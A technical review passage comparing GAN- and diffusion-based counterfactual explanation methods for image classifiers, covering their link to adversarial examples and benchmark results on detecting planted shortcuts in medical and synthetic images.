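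### Changing only what the classifier uses

The original Progressive Exaggeration could also change features that don't affect the classifier's output, because its discriminator compared each generated picture with real pictures that the classifier places in the requested bin, such as "90 percent melanoma". If those real pictures often contain a ruler, adding one makes a generated picture more likely to pass, even if rulers have no effect on the classifier's output.

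DeGrave and colleagues removed the requested output from the discriminator's inputs, so the discriminator checks only whether a picture looks like any real picture in the collection. The classifier's response is then the only part of training that directly pushes the generator to make a picture look more or less malignant. A change that doesn't affect this response has no benefit and makes the original picture harder to recover.

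They tested the new version with a red dot. First, they trained a melanoma classifier on pictures without dots, so it was unlikely to depend on one. Then they added a dot to the corner of every melanoma picture used to train the generators. The old version altered the dot when asked for a different diagnosis, which would have misled an auditor, and the new version left it unchanged. The test used a single artificial mark, far from the lesion. Physically linked properties, such as lighting and apparent skin tone, may still change together, because a picture that separates them could look unreal to the discriminator.

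The team took two further precautions. They compared a "benign" counterfactual with a "malignant" one instead of comparing either with the original photograph, so any blur or color errors that the generator adds to every picture appear in both images. They also retrained a generator from scratch and found that the same attributes differed between the paired images. Some choices remained a matter of judgment. For example, they lowered the weight on similarity to the original from 100 to 3 because the changes were otherwise hard to see, but a lower weight also lets the generator change other things more freely.

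Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to this approach because it explains one black box with another. When a counterfactual looks surprising, it can be hard to tell whether the classifier or the generator is responsible. Their method uses no generator. To turn a scan classified as healthy into one classified as diseased, it finds a similar scan that the classifier labels diseased and identifies the pixels sufficient for that label. It then shifts a small rectangle of the healthy scan toward those pixel values until the classification changes, enlarging the rectangle if necessary. Every change can be traced to a real scan, and the method gives the same result each time.

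Unlike GANs, however, this method can make an image-wide shortcut look local, because it searches for a small region that is enough to change the classifier's answer. A classifier that uses average brightness would change its answer if one rectangle became dark enough, just as darkening a single pixel was enough in the four-pixel example.

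## Diffusion counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Shifting one rectangle of a scan until the classifier changes its answer is one way to solve a more general problem. Given a picture $x$ and a classifier $f$, the task is to find the closest picture $x'$ that the classifier assigns to a chosen other class $y'$:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

The distance $d$ could be the total change over all pixels, for example. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed solving this problem to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. Someone who was refused a loan might learn that the bank's system would have approved it if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. But Browne and Swift point out in *Semantics and explanation* (2020) that researchers had been doing equivalent calculations since 2014 to produce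 adversarial examples, in which the change is too faint for people to see.

### Why the nearest picture can look unchanged

A linear classifier shows how changes too small to see can add up. Suppose it takes a gray picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, multiplies each of the 50,176 values by either 0.01 or -0.01, and adds up the results. For one picture the output is 5, and the answer changes if the output falls below 0. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the output reduces it by 50,176 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 5.02, which is just enough to change the answer. Each pixel moves by only about 2.5 gray levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is very hard to see. Changing a single pixel could not have this effect, because its value would have to change by more than 500.

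If the positive and negative weights are scattered at random, the change is a faint speckle. If all the weights are positive, the whole picture gets slightly darker, as in the four-pixel example. That is a correct explanation, but few people would notice such a small change.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive the general formula for linear models. If $w$ is the list of weights and $s$ is the output to be reached, the change is

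$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the example, $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 50,176 × 0.0001, or about 5, so each pixel changes by about 0.01, as before. With suitable settings, a standard counterfactual explanation method and two well-known attack methods all produce exactly this change.

The problem as stated does not require $x'$ to look like a real photograph of something different. Methods for explaining image classifiers add this requirement, usually by using a generator. Since 2022, many have used diffusion models instead of GANs.

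### How classifier gradients steer a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, software mixes a clean picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the picture gradually disappears. The network learns to estimate the noise, so it can produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To make a counterfactual, software adds only a moderate amount of noise to the original photograph, which preserves its rough structure, and then steers the denoising toward the other class.

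At each step, the software uses the classifier's gradient to shift the picture in the direction that raises the score of the desired class. But most classifiers were trained only on clean pictures, so their gradients are unreliable on noisy ones. The main diffusion methods solve this problem in different ways.

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, which finishes the denoising at every step to get a clean picture for the classifier. It computes the gradient on that clean picture and uses it to adjust the noisy one before the next step. Two penalties keep the result close to the original, one for differences in the features of another network and a small one for differences in pixels. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, DiME starts again with stronger steering. The repeated denoising takes a lot of computation. A counterfactual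 started from step 60 needs 60 + 59 + ... + 1 denoising steps, or about 1,800.

DVCE, introduced in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022), needs much less computation because it estimates the clean picture in a single step, by solving the mixing formula for $x_0$. Suppose $\alpha_t$ is 0.64, a clean pixel is 0.5 and its noise value is 0.2. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.52. If the network estimates the noise as 0.1, the estimate of the clean pixel is (0.52 - 0.06)/0.8, or 0.575. DVCE computes the classifier's gradient through this estimate and penalizes the total change in pixels. With an ordinary classifier, this still produced very small changes that resembled adversarial examples, so the researchers added a second classifier that is adversarially robust, meaning that it was trained to resist such changes. The gradients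 of robust classifiers tend to look like recognizable parts of objects.

ACE takes the opposite approach and starts from an adversarial attack. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) place a diffusion model in front of the classifier as a filter, which adds a little noise to the picture and then removes it. The attack then has to find a change that still affects the classifier after the filtering. For faces, they used 5 of 50 noise steps and 50 attack steps. In a second stage, ACE restores the original picture everywhere except in the areas that changed most. This is meant to undo accidental changes, such as a new hairstyle when only the smile should differ.

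*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, by Weng, Pegios and colleagues, combines several of these ideas in FastDiME. This method replaces DiME's repeated denoising with the one-step estimate, which made it about 20 times as fast as DiME. It also marks the changed areas during the search and repeatedly resets everything else to the original. Weng and colleagues point out that ACE restores the surroundings without using the classifier, so the restored picture could be classified as its original class again.

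| Method | Picture on which the gradient is computed | Uses a robust classifier | What keeps the result close to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Fully denoised at every step | No | Penalties on features and pixels |
| DVCE | One-step estimate | Yes, to explain ordinary classifiers | Penalty on total pixel change |
| ACE | Filtered by light noise and denoising | No | Pixel penalty, then a mask |
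| FastDiME | One-step estimate | No | Penalties on features and pixels, and a mask during the search |

### The risk of explaining the wrong classifier

DVCE combines the two classifiers' gradients using cone projection. If the gradients are less than 30 degrees apart, DVCE follows the robust classifier's gradient. Otherwise, it follows the direction closest to the robust gradient that is still within 30 degrees of the original classifier's gradient. In both cases, a small enough step will raise the original classifier's score for the desired class, so the method still depends on the classifier it is supposed to explain.

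But the visible part of the change may come from the robust classifier. Suppose a classifier recognizes tigers by fine grain, the robust classifier recognizes them by stripes, and the two gradients are at right angles. Each step of length 1 then moves the image 0.87 in the grain direction and 0.5 in the stripe direction. The grain is hard to see, and the denoising may remove much of it, so the viewer sees stripes appear and concludes that the first classifier uses them.

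Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested for this using a network with random weights. Since it had learned nothing, its counterfactuals should not have contained anything from the desired class. The team also tested trained ImageNet classifiers, starting with 300 photographs from six classes and generating counterfactuals for a related class, such as a leopard instead of a cheetah. They then used other classifiers, as a substitute for people, to check whether the results belonged to that class. The table gives the share of pictures assigned to the desired class, with and without cone projection.

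| Classifier to be explained | Its own answer, with (%) | Its own answer, without (%) | Other classifiers, with (%) | Other classifiers, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 0 | 0 | 14–23 | 0–4 |
| AlexNet | 99 | 98 | 32–43 | 3–10 |
| ConvNeXt | 95 | 83 | 28–54 | 1–20 |
| Swin | 90 | 71 | 30–64 | 1–28 |
| The robust classifier itself | 84 | 84 | 66–76 | 65–76 |

With cone projection, other classifiers assigned the random network's pictures to the desired class up to 23 percent of the time. Without it, they almost never did, so the features of that class must have come from the robust classifier. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every picture that does not change the prediction of the classifier being explained. This would remove all the random network's pictures, but it would not help with the tiger classifier, whose prediction changes because of the grain while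 the viewer sees the stripes.

For the ordinary classifiers, removing the projection mostly left changes that fooled only the classifier being explained. Väth and colleagues argue that low agreement among classifiers shouldn't count against an explanation method. If a classifier relies on features that have little to do with the class, an accurate counterfactual will change those features, and the changes may not affect other classifiers' predictions. A method that always produces a convincing leopard may therefore hide the classifier's reliance on such features.

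Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, also found that the robust classifier distorts DVCE's pictures, and proposed doing without it. They use a diffusion model that accepts a class name or a text description, and compare its predictions with and without that text. The difference shows how the diffusion model itself would make the picture look more like the class. In each patch of the picture, their method ignores the classifier's gradient if its direction differs too much from the diffusion model's.

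This removes the second classifier, but the explanation still depends on what the diffusion model has learned about the class. If a melanoma classifier relies on a pink tint that the diffusion model doesn't associate with melanoma, the filter could discard the gradient that would have revealed this. The method also works on a compressed version of the picture and leaves fine detail to a decoder. Farid and colleagues chose this design because they consider such detail unimportant, but it is the most important part of the picture for a classifier that uses film grain.

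### Whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing

Because the same formula covers counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks, researchers have argued about how they differ. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name" but suggested that attacks usually spread small changes over many pixels, whereas a good explanation changes only a few variables. It also suggested that adversarial images fall outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible world.

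Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. Attacks that change a single pixel are as concentrated as possible, and the change can be visible, yet they explain nothing. Other adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed, so they can exist in the world. Browne and Swift conclude that the two procedures are formally equivalent and differ in whether the inputs mean anything to people, as a loan applicant's income does and a single pixel's value does not.

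Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, agrees that the same calculation can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples but argues that they are different kinds of object. A classifier that is always right would have counterfactuals, since one can turn a 3 into the most similar 9, but no adversarial examples, since nothing fools it. An adversarial example must therefore be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original, whereas an attack only has to be close enough. Without this condition, an explanation could include unnecessary changes. For example, if the nearest successful loan application differs only in income, an explanation that also changes the applicant's gender would wrongly suggest that gender mattered.

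Freiesleben's definitions are clear, but they don't separate useful explanations from useless ones when a classifier relies on a shortcut. If a classifier labels a harmless mole "melanoma" because the photograph is slightly pinker, the new picture is misclassified and very close to the original, so it can be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. It is also what an auditor needs to see. For finding shortcuts, it matters more whether a person can recognize the change and whether the classifier responds to it consistently.

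Requiring a realistic picture isn't enough to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples either. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared an explanation method with an attack method, both of which search only among a generator's outputs. They proved that the two methods solve the same problem when they use the same generator and may change every feature. Their experiments used tabular data, such as loan records, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of data.

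### Adversarial changes among realistic pictures

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that most diffusion methods overlook this problem. They cite Stutz and others, who had found that a classifier's output can also vary erratically between realistic pictures. A method that stays among realistic pictures and stops at the first change of class may therefore stop at a change caused by this erratic variation.

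Imagine a series of realistic faces numbered from 0, a serious expression, to 10, a broad smile. A smile classifier's output rises from -5 to 5 over the series and passes zero at 5, but it also has a narrow spike above zero at 0.3. Starting from face 0, the closest face that the classifier labels "smiling" is face 0.3, which looks just like face 0. It is realistic and satisfies the formula better than face 5, but it gives no hint that the classifier uses the mouth.

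The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which Bender and colleagues developed, tries to ignore such spikes. It first trains a copy of the classifier to give the same answers on blended and deliberately disturbed pictures, using a design whose output changes more gradually. This process is called distillation. SCE then repeats the following steps:

1. Add noise to the current picture, denoise it with a diffusion model, and compute the copy's gradient through the whole denoising process.
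2. Change the picture in the direction that gradient indicates.
3. Block changes that an earlier counterfactual for the same picture has already used. If the first counterfactual removed a bow tie, the next one must leave the tie alone and might remove a hat instead.
4. Restore the areas that have changed little.
5. Run the original classifier and stop if its answer has changed.

In the smile example, the copy would have no spike at 0.3, so the search would continue toward 5. In a test on simple images of a gray square, SCE changed the classifier's answer almost every time with the smoothing and only 2 percent of the time without it.

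The copy introduces a risk similar to that of the robust classifier in DVCE. The risk is probably smaller, because the copy learns from the classifier under study and the search stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes. But training on disturbed pictures makes the copy less likely to use faint patterns. If the original relies on compression traces and the copy doesn't, the copy's gradient will lead the search to some other feature.

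Another approach limits where the picture can change. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object that a robust classifier can hide what the original one has learned. Their method, ECED, attacks the classifier through a diffusion model that works on compressed pictures. It draws a heatmap for the original class, treats the highlighted area as the foreground and sets the gradient to zero everywhere else. This pruning allows more attack steps without disturbing the background, and the resulting changes are large enough to see.

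ECED therefore has some of the same limits as heatmaps. If the heatmap highlights a skin lesion, the lesion can turn pinker but the surrounding skin can't, so a tint over the whole photograph would look like a change in the lesion. The diffusion model also receives the name of the desired class as text, so some of the changes may come from the text rather than the classifier. Augustin and colleagues had avoided this by using a diffusion model that wasn't conditioned on classes, although they then added the robust classifier.

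Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) present C-VCE in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. The diffusion network estimates whether a picture contains certain named concepts, then uses these estimates to guide the denoising. A user can switch a concept on or off and see how the picture changes. Because each change starts from a named concept rather than a search through pixels for a change of class, it is less likely to be meaningless speckle.

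C-VCE builds its own classifier into the diffusion model, so people who already have a skin-lesion classifier can't simply attach it to find out what their classifier uses. Users also have to choose the concepts in advance, so the method could show the effect of tint only if they had included it.

### How distance penalties can favor small patches

A search for the smallest change may also find a localized shortcut instead of an image-wide one. Suppose a classifier responds to both brightness and a mark in the corner, and either brightening all 50,176 pixels by 0.1 or changing a 20-by-20-pixel patch by 0.8 would alter its answer. The table compares the two changes by three measures of size.

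| Measure | Brightness, whole picture | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Total change over all pixels | 5,018 | 320 |
| Sum of squared changes | 502 | 256 |
| Largest change in any pixel | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The brightness shift is almost 16 times as large as the patch in total change and about twice as large in squared change, but much smaller when measured by the largest change in any one pixel. DVCE penalizes total change because this produces concentrated edits, and ACE can penalize either total or squared change. With a strong enough penalty of either kind, the counterfactual would show the mark, and the auditor might never learn that brightness matters too.

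For a classifier that uses only brightness, the penalty on total change is the same whether the added brightness is concentrated in a patch or spread over the whole picture. Brightening a dark patch of about 79 by 79 pixels by 0.8 gives a penalty of 5,018, the same as brightening every pixel by 0.1. The result then depends on the rest of the method, such as which version is more realistic according to the diffusion model.

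This calculation uses invented changes and doesn't establish why any particular method misses a shortcut. One experiment even suggests the opposite. Bender and colleagues trained the gray-square classifier to rely mainly on the brightness of the large background. When they removed the penalty on total change and the step that restores unchanged areas, SCE altered the background only about a quarter as often. These restrictions evidently did not prevent the complete method from finding a property that covers most of the picture.

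Masks could have a stronger effect than penalties, because they forbid changes outside the chosen area instead of just discouraging them. ACE and FastDiME mark the areas with the largest differences, so a faint tint over the whole picture may fall below the threshold everywhere and disappear. Weng and colleagues designed their mask on the assumption that shortcuts "tend to be highly localized", which is reasonable for the pacemakers and chest drains they wanted to remove. C-VCE also uses a mask, and *MaskDiME* (2026) uses two, guided by the classifier's gradients, to make its changes more spatially precise. That precision is a disadvantage when looking for an image-wide shortcut, so it would be worth running these methods without their masks as well.

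### When an invisible change is the right answer

If the search returns a picture that looks the same as the original, the change may still accurately show what the classifier uses, although the usual conclusion is that the search has found an adversarial example and explained nothing. The earlier experiments with planted signals and dataset signatures showed that networks can learn from fine grain, compression traces and noise. If a classifier relies on such a property, the nearest picture that it classifies differently should differ from the original in that property, and people may not be able to see the difference.

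How often this happens depends partly on why adversarial examples exist, which is still disputed. Freiesleben suggests that training pictures cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the nearest image that the classifier puts in a different class is likely to be in a region where the classifier is unreliable. On this view, an invisible change is weak evidence of what the classifier learned. But Freiesleben also describes work by Ilyas and others (2019), who found that adversarial examples can arise from patterns in the training data that are highly predictive but easily disturbed. The classifier is then using real information that people don't, and this may be a shortcut.

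Diffusion methods are poorly suited to telling these cases apart. Jeanneret and colleagues chose a diffusion model for ACE because it removes high-frequency changes, which they regard as useless to the viewer. Adding and removing noise can also replace a photograph's grain with generated grain. As with GANs, the counterfactual may then show a different feature.

An auditor can check for this by running the picture through the diffusion model without steering. If the classifier's answer still changes, the denoising has altered something the classifier uses. It also helps to run the search once without a generator and multiply the resulting change by about 20 to make it visible. If the change looks like fine grain, the next step is to add the same kind of grain to many other photographs. A classifier that has learned to use grain should shift toward the same class on most of them, while an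 accidental spike in its output should affect only the original picture and a few similar ones.

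## Testing counterfactual methods on models with planted shortcuts

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether counterfactual images show it changing. When heatmaps are tested with planted shortcuts, the score mostly depends on where the highlighted pixels are, so these tests don't work for shortcuts that cover the whole image. Counterfactual images can be tested on such shortcuts because researchers can measure how much the background's brightness or a tissue sample's staining differs between two images. Most of these counterfactual tests come from one group at the Technische Universität Berlin, which also developed several of the methods it compares.

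### A gray square, two hospitals and a copyright tag

Bender and colleagues used a dataset called Square to test a shortcut that covers most of the image. Each image shows a small gray square on a plain gray background, and only the two brightness levels and the square's position vary. The correct label depends on whether the square's brightness is above 0.5. In most training images, the background's brightness is on the same side of 0.5 as the square's. Because the background is larger and never moves, the network learns to use it instead of the square.

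The team also used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue samples from several hospitals, for tumor recognition. In their version, all the tumor samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so the color of the whole image can reveal the hospital. The team linked hospital to diagnosis but didn't plant a specific visual cue, so staining is only the most likely one.

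The localized shortcut used for comparison was a mark resembling a copyright tag, added to the bottom right corner of celebrity portraits so that it predicted whether the person was smiling. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) show heatmaps of a similar classifier that clearly highlight the mark.

### Measuring whether a counterfactual is right

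A method can achieve a high flip rate by producing adversarial examples. The non-adversarial rate is meant to detect this. Bender and colleagues train a copy of the classifier from different random starting weights to imitate the original, then calculate the share of flips that also change the copy's answer. If a method flips the classifier's answer on 50 pictures and 10 of those changes also flip the copy's answer, the rate is 20 percent. The copy's answer should change if the method altered something the classifier has learned to use, even if people can't see the change, but probably not if the method exploited an accidental quirk of the original network.

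The dominant-feature rate measures whether the counterfactuals change the feature that the classifier mainly relies on:

$$\text{dominant-feature rate} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the classifier's decision follows the dominant feature rather than the competing one, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often the counterfactuals change the dominant feature. If the classifier follows the background 90 percent of the time but only 45 percent of the counterfactuals change it, the rate is 45/90, or 50 percent. The rate exceeds 100 percent if a method changes the dominant feature more often than the classifier follows it.

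The last measure, gain, depends on a procedure for repairing classifiers called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe its steps:

1. Generate a counterfactual for a training picture.
2. Have a teacher, which can be a person or a program, decide whether the feature that should determine the label has changed.
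3. If it has not, add the counterfactual to the training data with the original picture's label.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged collection.

For example, a counterfactual might darken the background behind a bright square and so change the classifier's answer to "dark". The teacher sees that the square is still bright, so the picture goes into the training data as "bright". Many such pictures should teach the classifier to ignore the background. Gain is the share of the classifier's errors that this removes:

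$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

The team measures accuracy on test pictures without the planted correlation. If accuracy rises from 50 to 95 percent, the gain is 0.45/0.50, or 90 percent. A negative gain means the repair made the classifier worse.

### Results from 2025

The table gives Bender and colleagues' results for the same type of network, ResNet-18, on all three datasets. All values are percentages.

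| Dataset | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant-feature rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| Square | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Square | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | -3.3 |
| Square | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 93.4 |
| Camelyon17 | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| Camelyon17 | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 2.1 | -3.8 |
| Camelyon17 | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 16.3 |
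| Camelyon17 | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 22.0 |
| Copyright tag | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 |
| Copyright tag | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
| Copyright tag | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 8.3 |
| Copyright tag | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 69.6 |

On Square, only the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) reliably exposed the background. DiME's dominant-feature rate was zero, so its pictures would have given an auditor little reason to suspect the background. ACE had a perfect non-adversarial rate, but it flipped the prediction for so few pictures that this rate means very little.

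The flip rate alone is a poor predictor of whether retraining on a method's counterfactuals will improve the classifier. On Camelyon17, DiME flipped 93 percent of the pictures, yet retraining on its counterfactuals made the classifier slightly worse. SCE flipped only 53 percent, but all of these flips carried over to the copy. Its gain was still only 22 percent, so a shortcut in real tissue images was much harder to remove than one in drawings of gray squares.

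ACE did better on the copyright tag than on the two shortcuts that cover most or all of the picture. The contrast was even sharper in the CFKD study, which tried different counterfactual methods in the repair procedure. With ACE, accuracy on the tag data rose from 51.4 to 79.4 percent, almost the same as with SCE (79.6), but accuracy on Square and Camelyon17 did not improve. ACE's distance penalty could be one reason, although SCE has one too.

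### Why the older methods later did better on Square

The older methods did much better on Square in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026), which introduced a new method, DiDAE. In an earlier workshop version of that study, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), the older methods had shown almost no gain. The table shows the gain on Square in each of the group's four studies. The October 2025 values are calculated from the accuracies in the CFKD study, and the ± values are standard deviations over four runs.

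| Method | Bender and colleagues, June 2025 | Bender and colleagues, October 2025 | Bender and Morik, 2026 | Bender and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 ± 38.8 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 ± 3.5 |
| FastDiME | -3.3 | 75.7 | 8.8 | 66.3 ± 7.4 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 90.6 ± 1.0 |

The strength of the planted correlation does not explain the jump. In both 2026 studies, the background agreed with the label in 98 percent of the training pictures. The October 2025 study used a correlation of 0.96, which is equivalent to 98 percent agreement if both brightness levels are equally common (0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96). The studies also use the same formula for gain.

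The older methods did not get better at flipping the classifier either. In the June 2025 results, the share of all pictures with a flip that carried over to the copy (the flip rate times the non-adversarial rate) was about 9 percent for DiME and FastDiME and 3 percent for ACE. In October 2026, it was 8 percent for DiME, 7 percent for FastDiME and 1 percent for ACE, even though the team counted the better of two attempts for each picture.

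This suggests the retraining changed. The October 2026 study used 800 counterfactuals for training and 200 for validation, with one round of retraining. It also discarded a counterfactual if the classifier had misclassified the original picture, if the classifier's answer did not flip, or if the result looked too unlike the dataset. Bender and Morik describe no such filter. Filtering could help a method that produces only a few useful pictures, but the later study does not explain the rise or test this possibility.

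Chance may also play a part. ACE's average gain of 38.8 has an equally large standard deviation, as it would if two runs gained about 78 and two gained nothing. Chance is a less convincing explanation for DiME, whose four runs all gave similar results, far above the three earlier ones. FastDiME's gain of 75.7 in October 2025 shows that an older method could sometimes repair this classifier before the latest study.

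On Camelyon17, the gains hardly changed between June 2025 and October 2026. FastDiME's gain went from 16.3 to 15.3, for example, and SCE's from 22.0 to 22.2. The DiDAE study notes that a few reasonable counterfactuals may be enough for a large gain on a simple dataset, which fits this difference.

More than 90 percent of the older methods' attempts still failed to produce a flip that carried over, so their higher gains don't mean that an auditor could rely on them to expose the background. The October 2026 study replaced the dominant-feature rate with a similar score that also counts changing the dominant feature too often as an error. FastDiME averaged 55.3 percent on this score, with a standard deviation of 43.6, so what its counterfactuals showed varied greatly from run to run.

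### Editing one property at a time

The new method, DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder), edits pictures without using the classifier's gradient. An encoder such as CLIP first turns each picture into several hundred numbers. A dictionary lists directions in the space of these numbers, each ideally standing for one property, such as hair color. DiDAE moves a picture along one direction until it reaches the most extreme value found in a set of validation pictures. A diffusion model then turns the edited numbers back into a picture. To preserve the rest of the picture, DiDAE reuses noise calculated from the original, so that decoding the unedited numbers would return almost exactly the original picture.

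DiDAE chooses the direction of its edits by fitting a simple linear model that imitates the classifier. Suppose this model scores a Square picture as $2b + 0.5s$, where $b$ and $s$ are the brightness of the background and the square, each from -1 to 1, and a positive score means "bright". If both values are 0.8, the score is 2. Darkening the background to -1 lowers the score to -1.6 and flips the answer, while darkening the square to -1 lowers it only to 1.1. Comparing the two edits shows that the classifier depends mainly on the background. A method that followed the gradient would darken both at once, the background four times as much as the square.

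Bender and colleagues point out that SCE's ways of keeping changes sparse and counterfactuals diverse work only if features occupy separate parts of the image. If one counterfactual changes a tint over the whole image, the next has nothing left to change, because SCE has a rule against changing the same areas again. Square suits SCE because the square and the background occupy separate areas. Good results on Square therefore do not show that a method can separate a tint from the object it covers.

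Camelyon17 is a better test of this, since staining and tissue structure overlap. The team measured whether two counterfactuals for the same picture changed tumor probability and staining in different proportions. SCE scored 0 out of 100, meaning that both counterfactuals made the same kind of change. DiDAE hardly separated the two properties either, scoring only 7.9. DiDAE's gain was 35.0, with a standard deviation of 10.0, compared with 22.2 for a single run of SCE. On Square, DiDAE's gain was lower than SCE's, at 77.0 compared with 90.6, but DiDAE produced about 48 counterfactuals per second, while SCE needed about 50 seconds for each one.

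DiDAE also had a large advantage on Square because the team trained its encoder to predict the true brightness levels and positions, which made the encoder very likely to represent background brightness as a separate property. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut could not train such an encoder. Building the dictionary without labels made almost no difference (a gain of 78.2 instead of 79.2), but that version still used the same encoder. The Camelyon17 test is closer to a real audit because it used an existing encoder for tissue images and a dictionary learned without labels.

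DiDAE can show only properties that the encoder represents and the dictionary separates. CLIP retains traces of JPEG compression, so a suitable dictionary might contain a direction for them. However, none of these studies planted a shortcut based on compression or film grain.

### Checking that the intended property changed

DiDAE can also search a large dictionary for the directions that a classifier uses. It first selects directions that matter to the linear imitation and should be able to flip its answer. It then generates the pictures, runs the real classifier on them, and encodes them again. A flip is verified if the real classifier's answer changes and the new encoding confirms that the chosen property moved in the intended direction.

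The team tested this on a classifier trained to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, using only photographs of fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. The search ranked the water jet first among the 6,144 directions in a public dictionary. The linear model predicted 444 flips for it, of which 109 changed the real classifier's answer and 92 also passed the final check. Without these checks, a direction with the unhelpful automatic label "hertfordshire" would have ranked second because it had 309 predicted flips, but only 4 of them were verified.

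The test was easier than a real search because the team had selected the training photographs using the water-jet direction itself, so the dictionary was certain to contain the shortcut. In a test without a planted shortcut, the search found that a classifier of freight and passenger cars used railway tracks and sometimes labeled an empty track as a freight car. That finding is more impressive, although the edits often rearranged the whole scene instead of just adding rails. Verification confirms that the intended property changed, but not that everything else stayed the same.

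### Testing a shortcut that someone suspects

Weng and colleagues use FastDiME to test for a specific shortcut. They edit the pacemaker out of a chest X-ray and measure how much a disease classifier's output changes, rather than editing the X-ray until the classifier changes its answer. A second classifier, trained to recognize pacemakers, guides the editing. Training it requires images labeled for the suspected shortcut, so the method can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

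The team trained classifiers on three versions of the data, with the shortcut in 100, 75 and 50 percent of the pictures in the positive class and in 0, 25 and 50 percent of those in the other class. In the last version, the shortcut was therefore not correlated with the class. The table gives the average absolute change in the classifier's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, when FastDiME added or removed the shortcut.

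| Task | Suspected shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

In every case, the change grew as the planted correlation got stronger. The classifiers had also learned to use the shortcuts. With the strongest correlation, for example, the AUC for detecting an enlarged heart fell from 0.98 on test data with the same correlation to 0.58 on balanced data.

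But the output also changed when there was no correlation, perhaps because the editing altered other parts of the picture, so a change of 0.15 would be hard to interpret without a balanced classifier for comparison. The direction of the change can help. Removing pacemakers lowered the output by an average of 0.14 for the 75 percent classifier and raised it by 0.01 for the balanced one. But removing chest drains lowered the output by an average of only 0.01 for the 75 percent classifier and raised it by 0.01 for the balanced one, so this measure also missed a moderate correlation.

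All four suspected shortcuts are localized, which suits FastDiME's mask. Weng and colleagues suggest that the method could handle more diffuse ones if it allowed changes over a larger area.

### An oracle in place of a user

Most of the gain measurements use an oracle as the teacher instead of a person. The oracle is a classifier trained on data without the planted correlation. This makes the experiments repeatable, but it also builds in information that an auditor of an unknown shortcut lacks. An oracle can also accept a counterfactual in which the background changed too faintly for a person to notice. A high gain therefore shows that the counterfactuals are useful for retraining, but not that people can understand them.

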